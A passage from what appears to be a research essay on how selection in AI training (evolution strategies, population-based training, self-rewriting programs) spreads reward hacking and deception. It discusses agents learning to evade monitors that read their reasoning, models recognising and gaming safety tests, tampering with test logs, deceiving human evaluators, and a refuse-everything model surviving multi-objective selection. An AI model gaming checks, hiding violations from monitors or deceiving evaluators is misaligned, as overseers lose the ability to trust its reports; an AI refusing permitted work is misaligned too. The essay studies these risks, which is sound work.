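We can use the same numbers to estimate how much the penalty weakened the reasoning as a test. If one solution in ten is honest, and a monitor rejects any solution whose reasoning mentions a hack and accepts the rest, an accepted solution would have a 50% chance of being honest at the start of the run, as in the original example. By the end, the chance would be 23%. That is still higher than the 10% chance without the monitor, but training had removed most of the monitor's benefit.

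Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that this outcome follows from the incentives. An agent earns reward for completing a task and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule adds *g* to the reward, the monitor catches it with probability *q*, and the penalty is *L*, then violations pay whenever

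*g* > *qL*.

Training can therefore favour treating the rule as an obstacle. It also makes the agent better at evading the monitor, which lowers *q*. If the penalty is one and a half times the gain, violations bring a net gain on average once the monitor catches fewer than two in three. In Google's run, a monitor that relied on the model's reasoning would have fallen below that threshold, with the share of hacks it caught dropping from 89% to 64%.

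A larger penalty or a better monitor changes when breaking the rules benefits the agent. Baum accepts that better monitoring helps, but objects that the agent keeps training against whatever monitor is in place, and that a sufficiently capable agent might need to beat it only once. Separate alignment training may not solve this either, because an agent that can distinguish it from ordinary tasks can learn to follow the rules only during that training.

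Baum assumes that the monitor's verdict feeds into the reward. Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and Dragan and Popa give the accidental run as an example of why. In the comparison run, the model mentioned hacks in its reasoning about as often at the end as at the beginning, so developers could still have used that reasoning to decide whether to keep the model.

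## Evolution strategies: averaging a population instead of copying winners

Evolution strategies update a single central model using the scores of many altered versions of it, whereas population-based training copies the winning models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026) used this method to train all the weights of language models with billions of parameters, which many researchers had thought infeasible. They also report less reward hacking than with reinforcement learning, but the evidence comes from one small experiment.

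### One step of the algorithm

Each step has four parts:

1. The program makes *N* altered models by adding *σε* to the central model's weights *θ*, where *ε* holds a separate standard normal draw for every weight and *σ* sets the size of the noise.
2. It scores each altered model on the training tasks. The models always give their most likely answer, so any difference in score comes from the weights.
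3. It standardises the scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Call the result *Z*.
4. It discards the altered models and updates the central one, with a learning rate *α*:

*θ*ₙₑw = *θ* + *α* × (1/*N*) Σ *Z*ᵢ*ε*ᵢ.

Suppose a model has two weights, both 0.5, and only the first affects the score. Let *σ* be 0.1 and *α* be 0.05.

| Altered model | *ε*, first weight | *ε*, second weight | Score | *Z* |
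|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 70 | +1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 70 | +1 |
| C | −0.6 | 0.4 | 50 | −1 |
| D | −1.2 | −0.8 | 50 | −1 |

The average of *Zε* is 0.9 for the first weight and 0.3 for the second, so the central model moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.545, 0.515). The first weight rose because higher values scored better, while the second has no effect on the score and rose by chance.

### Why no altered model takes over

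No later model inherits model A's weights of 0.6 and 0.56, because every model in the next step is the new centre plus fresh noise. Without competing lineages, fixation in the literal sense cannot occur. The nearest equivalent is for the central model to acquire a trait, after which every altered model has it too unless the noise destroys it.

Because the standardised scores average zero, the update equals *α* × Cov(*Z*, *ε*), which has the same form as the selection term in the Price equation. Evolution strategies keep only this shift in the average. Population-based training also shifts the average by a covariance, but it does so by copying whole models, which keeps their combinations of traits intact.

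A single model that finds an exploit by chance therefore has limited influence. Suppose one of 30 altered models finds an exploit and the other 29 tie. The exploiting model's *Z* is then √29, or about 5.4, the highest value possible. With *α* equal to half of *σ*, as in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, that model's contribution moves the centre only 9% of the way towards it. If the exploit needs the whole alteration, the centre will not have it, and new noise is very unlikely to produce the same alteration. But if each small change in that direction raises the score a little, many altered models will score higher and the centre will move steadily towards the exploit.

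### How well it trains language models

The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, for example making 44 from 28, 3, 4 and 52. Qiu and colleagues trained seven models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 200 puzzles and tested them on 2,000 others. They used 30 altered models per step and the same settings throughout. They compared this with GRPO, several variants of it, and PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, and tuned these separately for each model. All methods had the same number of scored answers.

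| Model | Untrained | PPO | Best GRPO variant | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 13.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.7% | 14.2% | 31.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 10.0% | 20.1% | 43.8% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 57.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.4% | 11.2% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 3.2% | 35.3% | 47.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

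A population of 30 is surprisingly small, since earlier work used 10,000 or more for networks with only millions of weights. *Neural Thickets* (2026) suggests that a small population can work because good solutions fill a broad region around a pretrained model's weights and only a few directions matter for a given task.

Other studies have found a smaller advantage for evolution strategies, or none. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared evolution strategies with GRPO on two models and four tasks in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, and GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. On Countdown with Llama-3.2 1B, their evolution strategies run reached 15.2%, close to the 16.8% in the table, but their GRPO run reached 37.6%. Most of the disagreement on that model therefore seems to come from the GRPO baseline.

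Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found that evolution strategies scored slightly higher than GRPO on all four of their tasks, including Countdown (78.6% against 74.5%). Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, gave the noise a simpler structure so that the method needs much less computation. This let them train a small network using more than a million altered copies at once. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 35% on Countdown, compared with 23% for GRPO on the same hardware in the same time. The two methods look roughly comparable overall, and which one does better probably depends a lot on tuning.

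### The conciseness experiment

The claim about reward hacking is based on a separate experiment in which Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers. They used only two training prompts, one asking for the sum 3 + 5 and the other asking whether penguins can fly if all birds can. The eight test prompts were just as simple; one asked for the capital of France. Short strings of meaningless symbols could earn a high reward, so it evidently did not depend on whether an answer made sense.

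Both methods produced 30 responses per prompt at each step and ran for 1,000 steps, with four runs per setting. The GRPO settings differed in the strength, *β*, of a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far a model's outputs have moved from the original model's. Qiu and colleagues tried *β* = 0 and ten values from 0.01 to 1. They ran evolution strategies without the penalty, at three noise levels. The table shows the settings whose average reward exceeded 0.85.

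| Setting | Reward | KL divergence | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, *β* = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Sometimes |
| GRPO, *β* = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Sometimes |
| GRPO, *β* = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | None |
| GRPO, *β* = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | None |
| Evolution strategies, *σ* = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | None |
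| Evolution strategies, *σ* = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | None |

These averages exclude the models that hacked, so the first two rows may describe fewer than four runs each. Even so, evolution strategies gave much more consistent rewards, and its models stayed closer to the original model.

The evidence on hacking is weaker. Qiu and colleagues write that GRPO "sometimes" led to hacking at the two lowest penalties, but they don't say how many of the eight runs at those penalties hacked. If four did and none of the eight evolution strategies runs in the table did, the probability of such a split by chance alone would be about 4%. If only two did, it would be 23%.

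A small penalty was also enough to stop the hacking. At *β* = 0.0167, GRPO reached a reward of 0.911, almost level with the best result for evolution strategies. Reinforcement learning could therefore avoid this hack too, although evolution strategies did so without a penalty. Developers would have to search for the right penalty, and a penalty can do harm. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a case where a strong penalty cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% by holding the model to its original mix of honest and hacked answers, which training without the penalty would have improved.

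### Is a distribution of models harder to hack?

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. One is that the two methods introduce randomness at different points. GRPO picks each word or symbol of an answer at random, so over a long run a model may well produce an odd symbol that earns a reward, and training then reinforces it. Under evolution strategies, a symbol with a one-in-a-thousand chance never appears unless the noise makes it the most likely choice. If this is right, the models trained with evolution strategies did not hack because they never came across the hack.

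The other explanation is that evolution strategies optimise a whole distribution of models. They aim to maximise

*J*(*θ*) = average of *R*(*θ* + *σε*) over the noise *ε*,

where *R* is the score. A hack in the central model therefore counts only to the extent that altered models keep it. Suppose honest short answers earn 0.9 and survive the noise, while a hack earns 1.0 when intact and 0.2 when the noise breaks it. If a share *q* of altered models keep the hack, it earns 0.2 + 0.8*q* on average, which beats honesty when *q* is above 0.875. A hack that survives in half of the altered models loses, with 0.6. One that survives in nine out of ten wins, with 0.92.

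This mechanism therefore protects only against fragile hacks. Training works only if the noise is mild enough to leave the model's ordinary skills working, so a hack is at a disadvantage only if it is more fragile than those skills. Many hacks probably are not. For example, answering "no solution" to every puzzle, which could have earned marks on Xu and colleagues' faulty puzzle set, is simpler than solving the puzzles and may well survive more noise.

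Biologists know the same effect as survival of the flattest. When offspring differ randomly from their parents, a population on a tall, narrow fitness peak keeps losing descendants to the poor ground around it, and a lower but broader peak can do better. Harris gives a formula for peaks shaped like a bell curve. If the peak has height *f* and width *w* in each of *d* directions, mutations have size *σ*, and *ν* = *σ*²/*w*², the population's long-run growth factor is

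*f* × [2 / (2 + *ν* + √(*ν*² + 4*ν*))]^(*d*/2).

For evolution strategies, averaging the same bell curve over the noise gives the score of a centre that sits exactly on the peak:

*f* × (1 + *ν*)^(−*d*/2).

The table compares two peaks in ten directions.

| | Tall, narrow peak | Low, broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Width, as a multiple of *σ* | 2 | 4 |
| Average score, evolution strategies | 0.33 | 0.44 |
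| Growth factor, biological population | 0.08 | 0.17 |

The broad peak wins in both cases. The biological population loses more because mutations build up over generations, whereas evolution strategies draw fresh noise around one centre. Harris cites virus experiments that confirmed the biological prediction.

The broad peak's advantage depends on the size of the noise. With a tenth as much noise, the tall peak scores 0.99 and the broad peak 0.60. Sarkar and colleagues prove more generally that if the noise shrinks faster than 1/√*d* as the number of weights *d* grows, the update becomes an ordinary gradient step, which does not favor broad peaks. For seven billion weights, 1/√*d* is about 0.000012, and Qiu and colleagues' *σ* of 0.001 is more than 80 times larger. That suggests their noise was large enough to favor broad peaks, but the comparison is rough because the theorem describes a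 limit and assumes a particular scaling of the weights.

Some evidence supports the idea that broad peaks help. In 2018 work cited by Qiu and colleagues, Joel Lehman and others trained a network of about 167,000 weights and found that models produced by evolution strategies tolerated changes to their weights better than models produced by a method that improves a single solution. Gradient training can also favour flat regions, by penalising steep gradients. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), models trained this way had higher win rates than models trained with a KL penalty in all three runs, by 1.6 to 3.2 points.

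Other evidence makes separate peaks look less likely. Hoy and colleagues blended the weights of a model trained by evolution strategies with those of one trained by GRPO, in several proportions, and accuracy did not drop sharply in any of the blends. The two solutions therefore appear to lie in one connected region of good performance. None of the tasks involved a known hack, though, so the result might not hold for a model that has learned one.

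Researchers could test the distribution explanation directly with little compute. They could take a GRPO model that answers in meaningless symbols, make a few hundred copies with noise of *σ* = 0.001, and count how many still answer in symbols. If nearly all do, the explanation fails for this hack. They could also continue training the hacked model with evolution strategies and see whether it recovers. Nobody seems to have published either test or a repeat of the conciseness experiment.

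Robustness could also be a problem for developers. Any hack that a model does learn through evolution strategies will tend to survive small changes to the weights, so light fine-tuning may not remove it.

### Drift in weights that do not affect the score

In the two-weight example, the second weight moved for no reason. Hoy and colleagues worked out how far this takes a real model. Where a weight has no effect on the score, *Z* and *ε* are unrelated, so the average of *N* products has a variance of 1/*N*. Each step then adds *α*²/*N* to the variance of that weight. After *T* steps with *d* such weights,

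expected squared distance from the start = *α*²*Td*/*N*.

As in the Wright–Fisher model, drift is inversely proportional to the population size. Hoy and colleagues trained a model with about four billion weights on four tasks in turn, using *α* = 0.00075 and *N* = 30. If every weight drifted freely, the formula gives a distance of 87 after the first 100 steps and 173 after 400, and they measured 87.28 and 173.00. GRPO, which learned the same tasks about as well, moved the model by only 1.84. Nearly all the movement under evolution strategies was therefore drift.

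Much of this drift should be harmless because it is close to random. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proves that if safety-related behaviour depends on a small set of directions, a random change to the weights is extremely unlikely to overlap with them much. It adds that ordinary fine-tuning often damages this behaviour because its changes aren't random.

But a long enough random walk still causes damage. Over the four tasks, Hoy and colleagues' evolution strategies model fell from 77.5% to 73.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the GRPO model rose to 78.3%. On an instruction-following test, evolution strategies gained 2.2 points while GRPO lost 1.3. Abdi and colleagues trained a smaller model on Countdown alone and tracked HellaSwag, a benchmark of skills the model already had. With evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag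 accuracy kept falling, to about 10% below its best, while the GRPO model stayed stable.

Hoy and colleagues also measured how much training changed the model's outputs on other tasks relative to the task it was learning. The ratio averaged 0.53 for evolution strategies and 0.23 for GRPO. With three runs each and a standard deviation of 0.41 for evolution strategies, that difference could easily be due to chance. The difference in the weights is clear, but its effect on behaviour is less certain.

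These results cast doubt on Qiu and colleagues' suggestion, based on the lower rate of reward hacking, that models trained with evolution strategies are less likely to lose their ethical guardrails. Guardrails usually have no effect on a score for arithmetic or brevity, so selection does not preserve them while the weights drift. However, neither study of forgetting measured guardrails, so they may be harder to lose than general knowledge.

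Developers can reduce the drift by using a larger population or stopping training earlier. At the same learning rate, using 3,000 altered models instead of 30 would cut the distance tenfold, and the more efficient method of Sarkar and colleagues makes populations that large practical. When Hoy and colleagues trained for 300 steps per task instead of 100, the model was more accurate on each task by itself but lost much more of what it had learned on earlier tasks.

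## Subpopulations and multiple objectives

The calculations so far assume that any model can overwrite any other. Many systems restrict copying, usually to stop an early winner from taking over. These restrictions can raise or lower a rare trait's chance of fixation.

### Copying along a network

Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Dynamics on Graphs*, placed each member of a population at a node of a network. Each step copies one member, chosen as in the Moran model. The copy from node *i* replaces the member at node *j* with probability *w*ᵢⱼ. If every pair of nodes has the same *w*, the population is well mixed and the earlier formulas apply.

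"Evolutionary Dynamics on Graphs" defines a node's temperature as the sum of the probabilities leading into it, so a hot node's occupant changes often. The paper proves that a network gives the same fixation probability as a well-mixed population if and only if all its nodes have the same temperature. Rings and regular grids meet this condition.

In a one-way line of *N* members, each member can replace only its right-hand neighbour. Nothing replaces the leftmost member, so a trait can take over only if it starts there. A trait that starts in a random member therefore has a 1/*N* chance of taking over, however much it helps or harms.

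A star has the opposite effect. It has one central node, and every other node connects only to the centre. For large *N*, a trait that starts at a random node takes over with probability

(1 − 1/*r*²) / (1 − 1/*r*²ᴺ),

the well-mixed formula with *r*² in place of *r*. To spread from one outer node to another, the trait must be copied into the centre and then out again before something overwrites it, so its advantage counts twice. A 10% advantage then gives a chance of about 0.17 instead of 0.09.

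This result depends on the order of births and deaths, and on where the trait first appears. Under the death-birth rule, a random member dies first and its neighbours compete to fill its place. *Graph-structured populations elucidate the role of deleterious mutations in long-term evolution* (Sharma, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives exact formulas for the star under this rule. The table shows fixation probabilities for a population of forty members.

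| Network and rule | *r* = 1.1 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well mixed, birth first | 0.093 | 0.025 | 0.0017 |
| Star, birth first, trait starts at a random node | 0.166 | 0.025 | 0.00007 |
| Star, birth first, trait starts in a new copy | 0.009 | 0.0013 | 0.000004 |
| Star, death first, trait starts at a random node | 0.027 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| One-way line, birth first | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

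When births come first, most new copies land in the centre, where the next copy from an outer node soon overwrites them, which is why a trait that starts in a new copy does so badly. When deaths come first, an outer member nearly always dies, and a copy of the centre replaces it, whatever the centre's fitness. The chance of fixation is then about *r*/*N*, so selection hardly matters.

No row matches population-based training exactly. Its traits can arise at any worker during training, which fits a random starting node. Its exploit step identifies a weak model and then finds a replacement, as in the death-birth rule, but it chooses the model to overwrite by its score.

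Many other networks share the star's dependence on the rule. Hindersin and Traulsen (2015), in *Most Undirected Random Graphs Are Amplifiers of Selection for Birth-Death Dynamics*, found that almost all random two-way networks strengthen selection when births come first and weaken it when deaths do. But Svoboda, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *Amplifiers of selection for the Moran process*, found networks that strengthen selection under both rules. The average time to fixation also grows without limit as amplification increases, according to EvoLudo's *Evolutionary graph theory*.

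A population can do well in the long run even if helpful traits rarely become fixed. In the third row, a helpful trait rarely takes over, but it does so about 2,500 times as often as the harmful one, compared with 56 times in a well-mixed population. Sharma and colleagues found that stars of this kind eventually reach a higher average fitness than well-mixed populations because they reject harmful mutations so effectively. In model training, however, a harmful trait is one that lowers the score, so such a network would also reject honest behaviour if cheating scored higher.

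### Islands

Most real systems divide the population into groups, or islands, in which models copy one another, and the islands occasionally exchange members. Takeo Maruyama showed in 1970 that this division need not change a trait's chance of taking over. *The propagation of a cultural or biological trait by neutral genetic drift* explains that the chance is the same as in one well-mixed population of the same total size if migration is conservative, meaning that each island sends out as many members as it takes in. Four islands of ten models would therefore give a trait with a 10% advantage the same 9% chance as one group of forty, although a takeover would usually take longer.

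This rule does not hold when migration is uneven. In *Frequent asymmetric migrations suppress natural selection in spatially structured populations*, Abbara and Bitbol (2023) modelled islands that grow and then exchange members. When migration is frequent, any imbalance between how many members an island sends and receives weakens selection. Amplification like the star's occurs only when migration is rare and the advantage is very small.

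Emptying islands at random and refilling them from others also weakens selection. Barton (1993) showed in *The probability of fixation of a favoured allele in a subdivided population* that this can greatly reduce a slightly helpful trait's chance of taking over. *Selection in a Subdivided Population With Local Extinction and Recolonization* adds that it also makes harmful traits more likely to become fixed.

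Program search with language models uses a similar process. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, keeps several islands of programs. A language model reads high-scoring programs from one island and writes a new one, which joins the same island. Every few hours, the system empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island. The main measure was solution quality. On the problem of finding as many points as possible with no three in a line, FunSearch found 512 points in eight dimensions, while the previous record was 496.

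These resets favour whole islands with high scores. With ten islands, a program family that always ranks at the top would spread on average from one island to two, four, eight and then all ten, so isolation would delay its takeover by only four resets. If a trait barely affects the score, the resets are almost random with respect to it, because other differences decide which islands survive, and the theory of random extinction is a reasonable guide. If the program chosen to restart an island has an unwanted habit, that habit starts at 100% frequency on the island, although the language model may remove it when it writes new versions.

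### Separating short-term from long-term selection

*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) uses subpopulations to counter population-based training's greedy selection for quick gains. Its method, FIRE PBT, arranges the subpopulations in a chain. It selects models in the last subpopulation by their ordinary score, and models in each earlier one by how quickly they improve when trained with the next subpopulation's hyperparameters.

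Separate workers called evaluators measure this. An evaluator copies the weights of a model in one group and the hyperparameters of the best model in the next group, then trains. If it improves significantly faster than that best model did from a similar score, the best model copies the evaluator's weights. Weights pass between groups in one direction only. Within each group, the bottom quarter copies from the top quarter as usual, every 2,400 training steps in the image experiments.

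Those experiments trained image classifiers on ImageNet with 50 workers, made up of 18 evaluators and four groups of eight. The researchers then trained a new network with each method's best learning-rate schedule. The schedule from ordinary population-based training gave 71.7% test accuracy, and FIRE PBT's gave 76.5%, almost the same as the 76.6% from a hand-tuned schedule. Even with 22 workers, FIRE PBT reached 76.0%.

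A trait that arises in the last group cannot spread back up the chain, so copying can carry it to at most eight of the 32 models. *Impact of complex spatial population structure on early and long-term adaptation* (2024) finds that in a biological version of such a chain, strongly one-way migration reduces a trait's chance of fixation to that of a neutral trait, whatever its fitness. FIRE PBT differs because weights move only after a successful comparison. Its selection for fast improvement could also favour models that learn to cheat easily, since a model that is about to learn a cheat will improve very quickly. The FIRE PBT experiments did not test for this possible weakness.

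Doulazmi and colleagues separated the time scales more simply in Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training (MF-PBT, 2025). It divides 32 agents into four groups of eight, each with its own selection interval of 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps. At each selection, copies of a group's top two agents replace its bottom two, and better agents from other groups can replace those ranked fifth and sixth. An agent copied from a slower group brings its weights and hyperparameters, but one from a faster group brings only its weights, because its hyperparameters may have been chosen for quick gains.

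| Robot, after a billion steps | Random search | Ordinary method | MF-PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

MF-PBT did best on all five robots. It did worse when the researchers stopped migration or let hyperparameters move freely between groups. It improved performance even when every agent kept the same fixed hyperparameters, so part of the benefit came from how it copies weights.

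The restriction on hyperparameters would not stop an exploit, because exploits are stored in the weights. If one agent in the fastest group starts with an exploit that always beats honest work, the exploit spreads to the whole group after 4 million steps on average. The next group imports two copies at 10 million steps, and all its agents have the exploit by 30 million. The exploit reaches every agent in the slowest group by 150 million. In a single population of 32 that selects every million steps, the same exploit would take over in about 6 million. Subpopulations make the takeover 25 times slower, but it still finishes in the first sixth of a billion-step run.

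### Selecting for novelty

Another way to preserve lineages is to reward models for being different. Liang and colleagues do this in Evolutionary Population-Based Training (EPBT), which trains 40 image classifiers. Each generation keeps 20 of them, called elites, and replaces the other 20 with new models. Each new model inherits the weights of the better of two randomly chosen models, receives altered hyperparameters, and trains for eight epochs (passes through the data).

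Normally, the elites are the 20 highest scorers. Every five generations, the system switches a novelty rule on or off. When the rule is on, the system takes the 30 highest scorers and keeps as elites the 20 that differ most from the others in which of 400 validation images they classify correctly.

With a small network on CIFAR-10, EPBT reached 92.8% test accuracy, compared with 91.5% for ordinary population-based training and 92.4% for a single model. EPBT also evolved the training objective and had models learn from the best model's predictions. The researchers did not test novelty separately, so it may have contributed little.

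The effect of novelty on an unwanted trait depends on how common the trait is. Suppose the 30 candidates are identical except that *c* of them share a cheat that changes their results on *x* images. Each model with the cheat then has a total difference of (30 − *c*)*x* from the other candidates, and each model without it has a total difference of *cx*. The rule therefore protects whichever group is smaller. A trait that does not affect those 400 answers gets no protection and spreads or disappears with whatever model has it.

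### Selecting on several scores

*Multi-Objective Population Based Training* (Dushatskiy, Chebykin and colleagues, 2023) changed the ranking so that selection could use several scores at once. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Models that no other model dominates form the first front. Removing them and repeating the comparison gives the second front, and so on.

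Within the first front, the model with the highest first score ranks first. Each later place goes to the model farthest from those already ranked, which keeps the population spread out. Every two epochs, copies of models from the top quarter replace the bottom quarter.

The researchers trained populations of 32 on three kinds of trade-off: precision against recall, accuracy against fairness, and accuracy on ordinary images against accuracy on images altered to fool the classifier. They compared methods by hypervolume. For two scores, this is the area that the first front covers above a fixed reference point. The new method beat its rivals on every task. On CIFAR-10 test data, selecting on ordinary accuracy alone gave a hypervolume of 24.5, and the new method gave 35.0. Its lead over random search was smaller, at 35.4 to 33.8 on validation data.

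One fairness experiment shows what could go wrong if a safety test were one of the scores. The classifiers had to predict whether people in photographs had been labelled attractive, and the fairness score compared the predictions for men and women. Many models in the population gave everyone the same answer. These models were useless, but their fairness score was perfect, so a more accurate model with a lower fairness score could not dominate them.

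A language model that refuses nearly every request could survive in the same way. Suppose a population of eight has these four models in its first front.

| Model | Task score | Safety score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats on tasks | 90 | 40 | 1 |
| Refuses nearly everything | 10 | 100 | 2 |
| Honest, more cautious | 70 | 80 | 3 |
| Honest, more capable | 80 | 70 | 4 |

Only the top two are copied, so the next round has more cheats and more refusals. Minimum scores would help. If developers require at least 50 on tasks and 60 on safety, and rank every model that fails below every model that passes, the two honest models are copied instead. Dushatskiy and colleagues tried a similar minimum for accuracy. It reduced the number of useless classifiers but hardly improved hypervolume, so they left it out of their main experiments.

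Minimum scores do not help against a model that games both tests. If the cheating model learns to recognise the safety test and scores 95, it dominates both honest models. A safety score therefore works against cheating only as far as the test can detect it.

Adding scores also weakens selection on each one. If the scores are independent, a population of 32 has on average about four undominated models with two scores, nine with three and fifteen with four. The top quarter has only eight places, so with three or more scores the undominated models usually fill it, and the distance rule determines which of them get copied.

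Traits that none of the scores measure are still subject to drift and hitchhiking. Models with widely different scores can still be related, because one founder's descendants can spread along the whole Pareto front as their hyperparameters change.

### Slower takeover and slower removal

Diversity is most useful when developers discover a flaw in the score during training. In the MF-PBT example, suppose they fix the grader after 20 million steps. A single population would already consist entirely of cheats, so selection would have no honest models to copy. With four groups, the two slowest would still have 16 honest models, which could now outscore the cheats and spread. If the developers fixed the grader after 150 million steps instead, this advantage would be gone.

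The same separation delays the removal of cheats after the fix. If they have filled the slowest group by then, replacing them all with honest models from elsewhere takes three rounds of selection, or between 100 and 150 million steps. Even a trait that clearly lowers the score can last up to 50 million steps in that group before its models are next compared.

FIRE PBT's one-way chain could protect honest models for longer, because the first group never receives weights from the others. But the first group's models train on the same tasks as the others, so they could learn the same cheat independently. A group trained with a different grader, or a set of checkpoints saved before the cheat appeared, would be a better reserve of honest models.

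Diversity also makes a rare trait harder to find. If all 32 models cheat, testing any one of them thoroughly should reveal the cheating, but if only one does, a random sample of three will include that model only about 9% of the time. Developers therefore need to test the particular model they plan to release, since a clean result for another model in the population is weak evidence about it.

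## When models write their own successors

Population-based training and evolution strategies vary models at random, but a model that rewrites its own code or instructions can propose changes that look likely to help. The variation may then favour some traits before anyone scores the results.

A trait can therefore become common without any selection. Suppose that programs lacking a trait add it to 10% of the successors they write, and programs that have it leave it out of 2%. If humans keep successors at random, the trait's share will settle at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.02), or 83%. In the Price equation, all of this change belongs to the mutation term. An increase in cheating after several rounds of self-rewriting is weak evidence of selection unless somebody has also run the rewriting without selection for comparison.

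### A tree of programs

In Harris's infinite tree of programs, each program proposes successors with fixed probabilities, and no branch leads back to an earlier program. A program's fitness is the computing power that humans allocate to its descendants. Humans might base that amount on how well the program does a job or on their own judgement after talking to it.

Average fitness can fall in this model. If each program has only one possible successor, every successor could be worse than its parent.

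Long-run success depends on how a whole lineage grows. Start with one unit of a program, let its descendants multiply freely, and write *Z*(*t*) for their total after *t* generations. Each generation multiplies *Z* by the lineage's mean fitness at that time. Harris defines the lineage exponent as

*g* = limit of *Z*(*t*)^(1/*t*) as *t* grows,

which is the geometric mean of those multipliers. Real computing power is limited, so what matters is each lineage's share of the total.

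If one lineage has a constant fitness of 1.1 and another has a constant fitness of 1.0, their exponents are also 1.1 and 1.0, and the ratio of the first lineage's size to the second's grows by 10% per generation.

| Generation | Growth in the ratio | Fitter lineage's share, from 50% | Fitter lineage's share, from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6-fold | 72% | 2.6% |
| 25 | 10.8-fold | 92% | 9.9% |
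| 50 | 117-fold | 99.2% | 54% |
| 100 | 13,781-fold | 99.99% | 99.3% |

Harris proves that a lineage always takes over if its exponent is higher than that of the rest of the population. High initial fitness is not enough to take over. Suppose one program has a fitness of 2 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.0. Another has a fitness of 0.8, but its descendants have 1.1. The second lineage is larger from generation 11 onwards. Erratic growth is also a disadvantage, even when average fitness is high. A lineage that alternates between 1.5 and 0.6 has an average fitness of 1.05, but it shrinks by 10% every two generations, so a lineage with a constant fitness of 1.0 eventually overtakes it.

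A trait that makes a program worse at its present task can spread if it makes the program better at designing successors. Some systems deliberately select for the ability to design successors. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* describes an earlier system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that ranks each program by a measure of its whole line of descendants instead of by its own score.

### Locked copies

Harris gives a condition under which fitness does approach its maximum. Every program must have at least some fixed chance, *η*, of proposing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only ever produces more locked copies. If the fitness of the programs that the process can reach also has an upper limit, *f*\*, then the population's mean fitness approaches *f*\*. Nearly all the programs end up within any chosen distance of *f*\*, however small.

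The reason is that, for any threshold just below *f*\*, some reachable program has a fitness above it, and that program's locked copies keep growing faster than the threshold rate. Other programs fall behind because those below the threshold grow too slowly, and unlocked ones above it lose at least a share *η* of their offspring to the locked group in every generation.

Locked copies can take over even when the chance of locking is small. Suppose a program has a fitness of 2, and 1% of its offspring are locked copies while the other 99% are redesigned versions with a fitness of 1. The locked copies double every generation and outnumber everything else by the eighth.

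The theorem implies that locked programs eventually make up almost the whole population, so fitness reaches its maximum in a population that has mostly stopped redesigning itself. Harris also considers a weaker condition, under which each program has a fixed chance of proposing a successor at least as fit as itself. This condition keeps long-run growth above a minimum, but mean fitness can rise and fall forever.

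High fitness also does not guarantee high true value. If average true value varies smoothly with fitness and is bounded, the population's expected true value approaches the average at *f*\*, which could be good or bad. Even a tiny remaining share of bad programs matters if a single one can cause a catastrophe.

### When deception adds to fitness

To model deception, Harris splits fitness into two parts:

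*f* = *f*_C + *f*_D,

where *f*_C comes from real capability and *f*_D from manipulating the people who evaluate the program. Programs inherit the two parts independently. With locked copies and a limit on fitness, both parts then approach their highest reachable values. The reason is simple: total fitness can reach its maximum only if neither part falls short of its own.

The size of the reward for deception affects only how fast deception spreads. If capability contributes 2.0 to fitness and deception adds 0.1, deceptive programs have a 5% advantage and need about 94 generations to grow from 1% of the population to half. The theorem describes the long-run limit, so it doesn't imply that deception will be common after ten generations.

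This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If programs can be deceptive only by giving up some capability, a program may be unable to reach both maxima. Suppose the honest design scores 2.0 and the deceptive one scores 1.8 for capability plus 0.1 for deception. The honest design wins, 2.0 to 1.9. If deception reduces capability by only 0.05, the deceptive design wins, 2.05 to 2.0. Humans can also make *f*_D negative by catching deception and cutting the program's computing power, and selection then works against deception.

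Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. Harris says this could remove the selection for deceiving human evaluators, since a program would gain nothing by flattering or misleading them, but accepts that it would not stop reward hacking.

That benefit is limited because developers cannot write an objective test for everything they want, and people still read the results of automatic tests. A program that tampers with its test log gives those readers a false belief about what it can do, which counts as deception under the functional definition used earlier.

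### A model without chance

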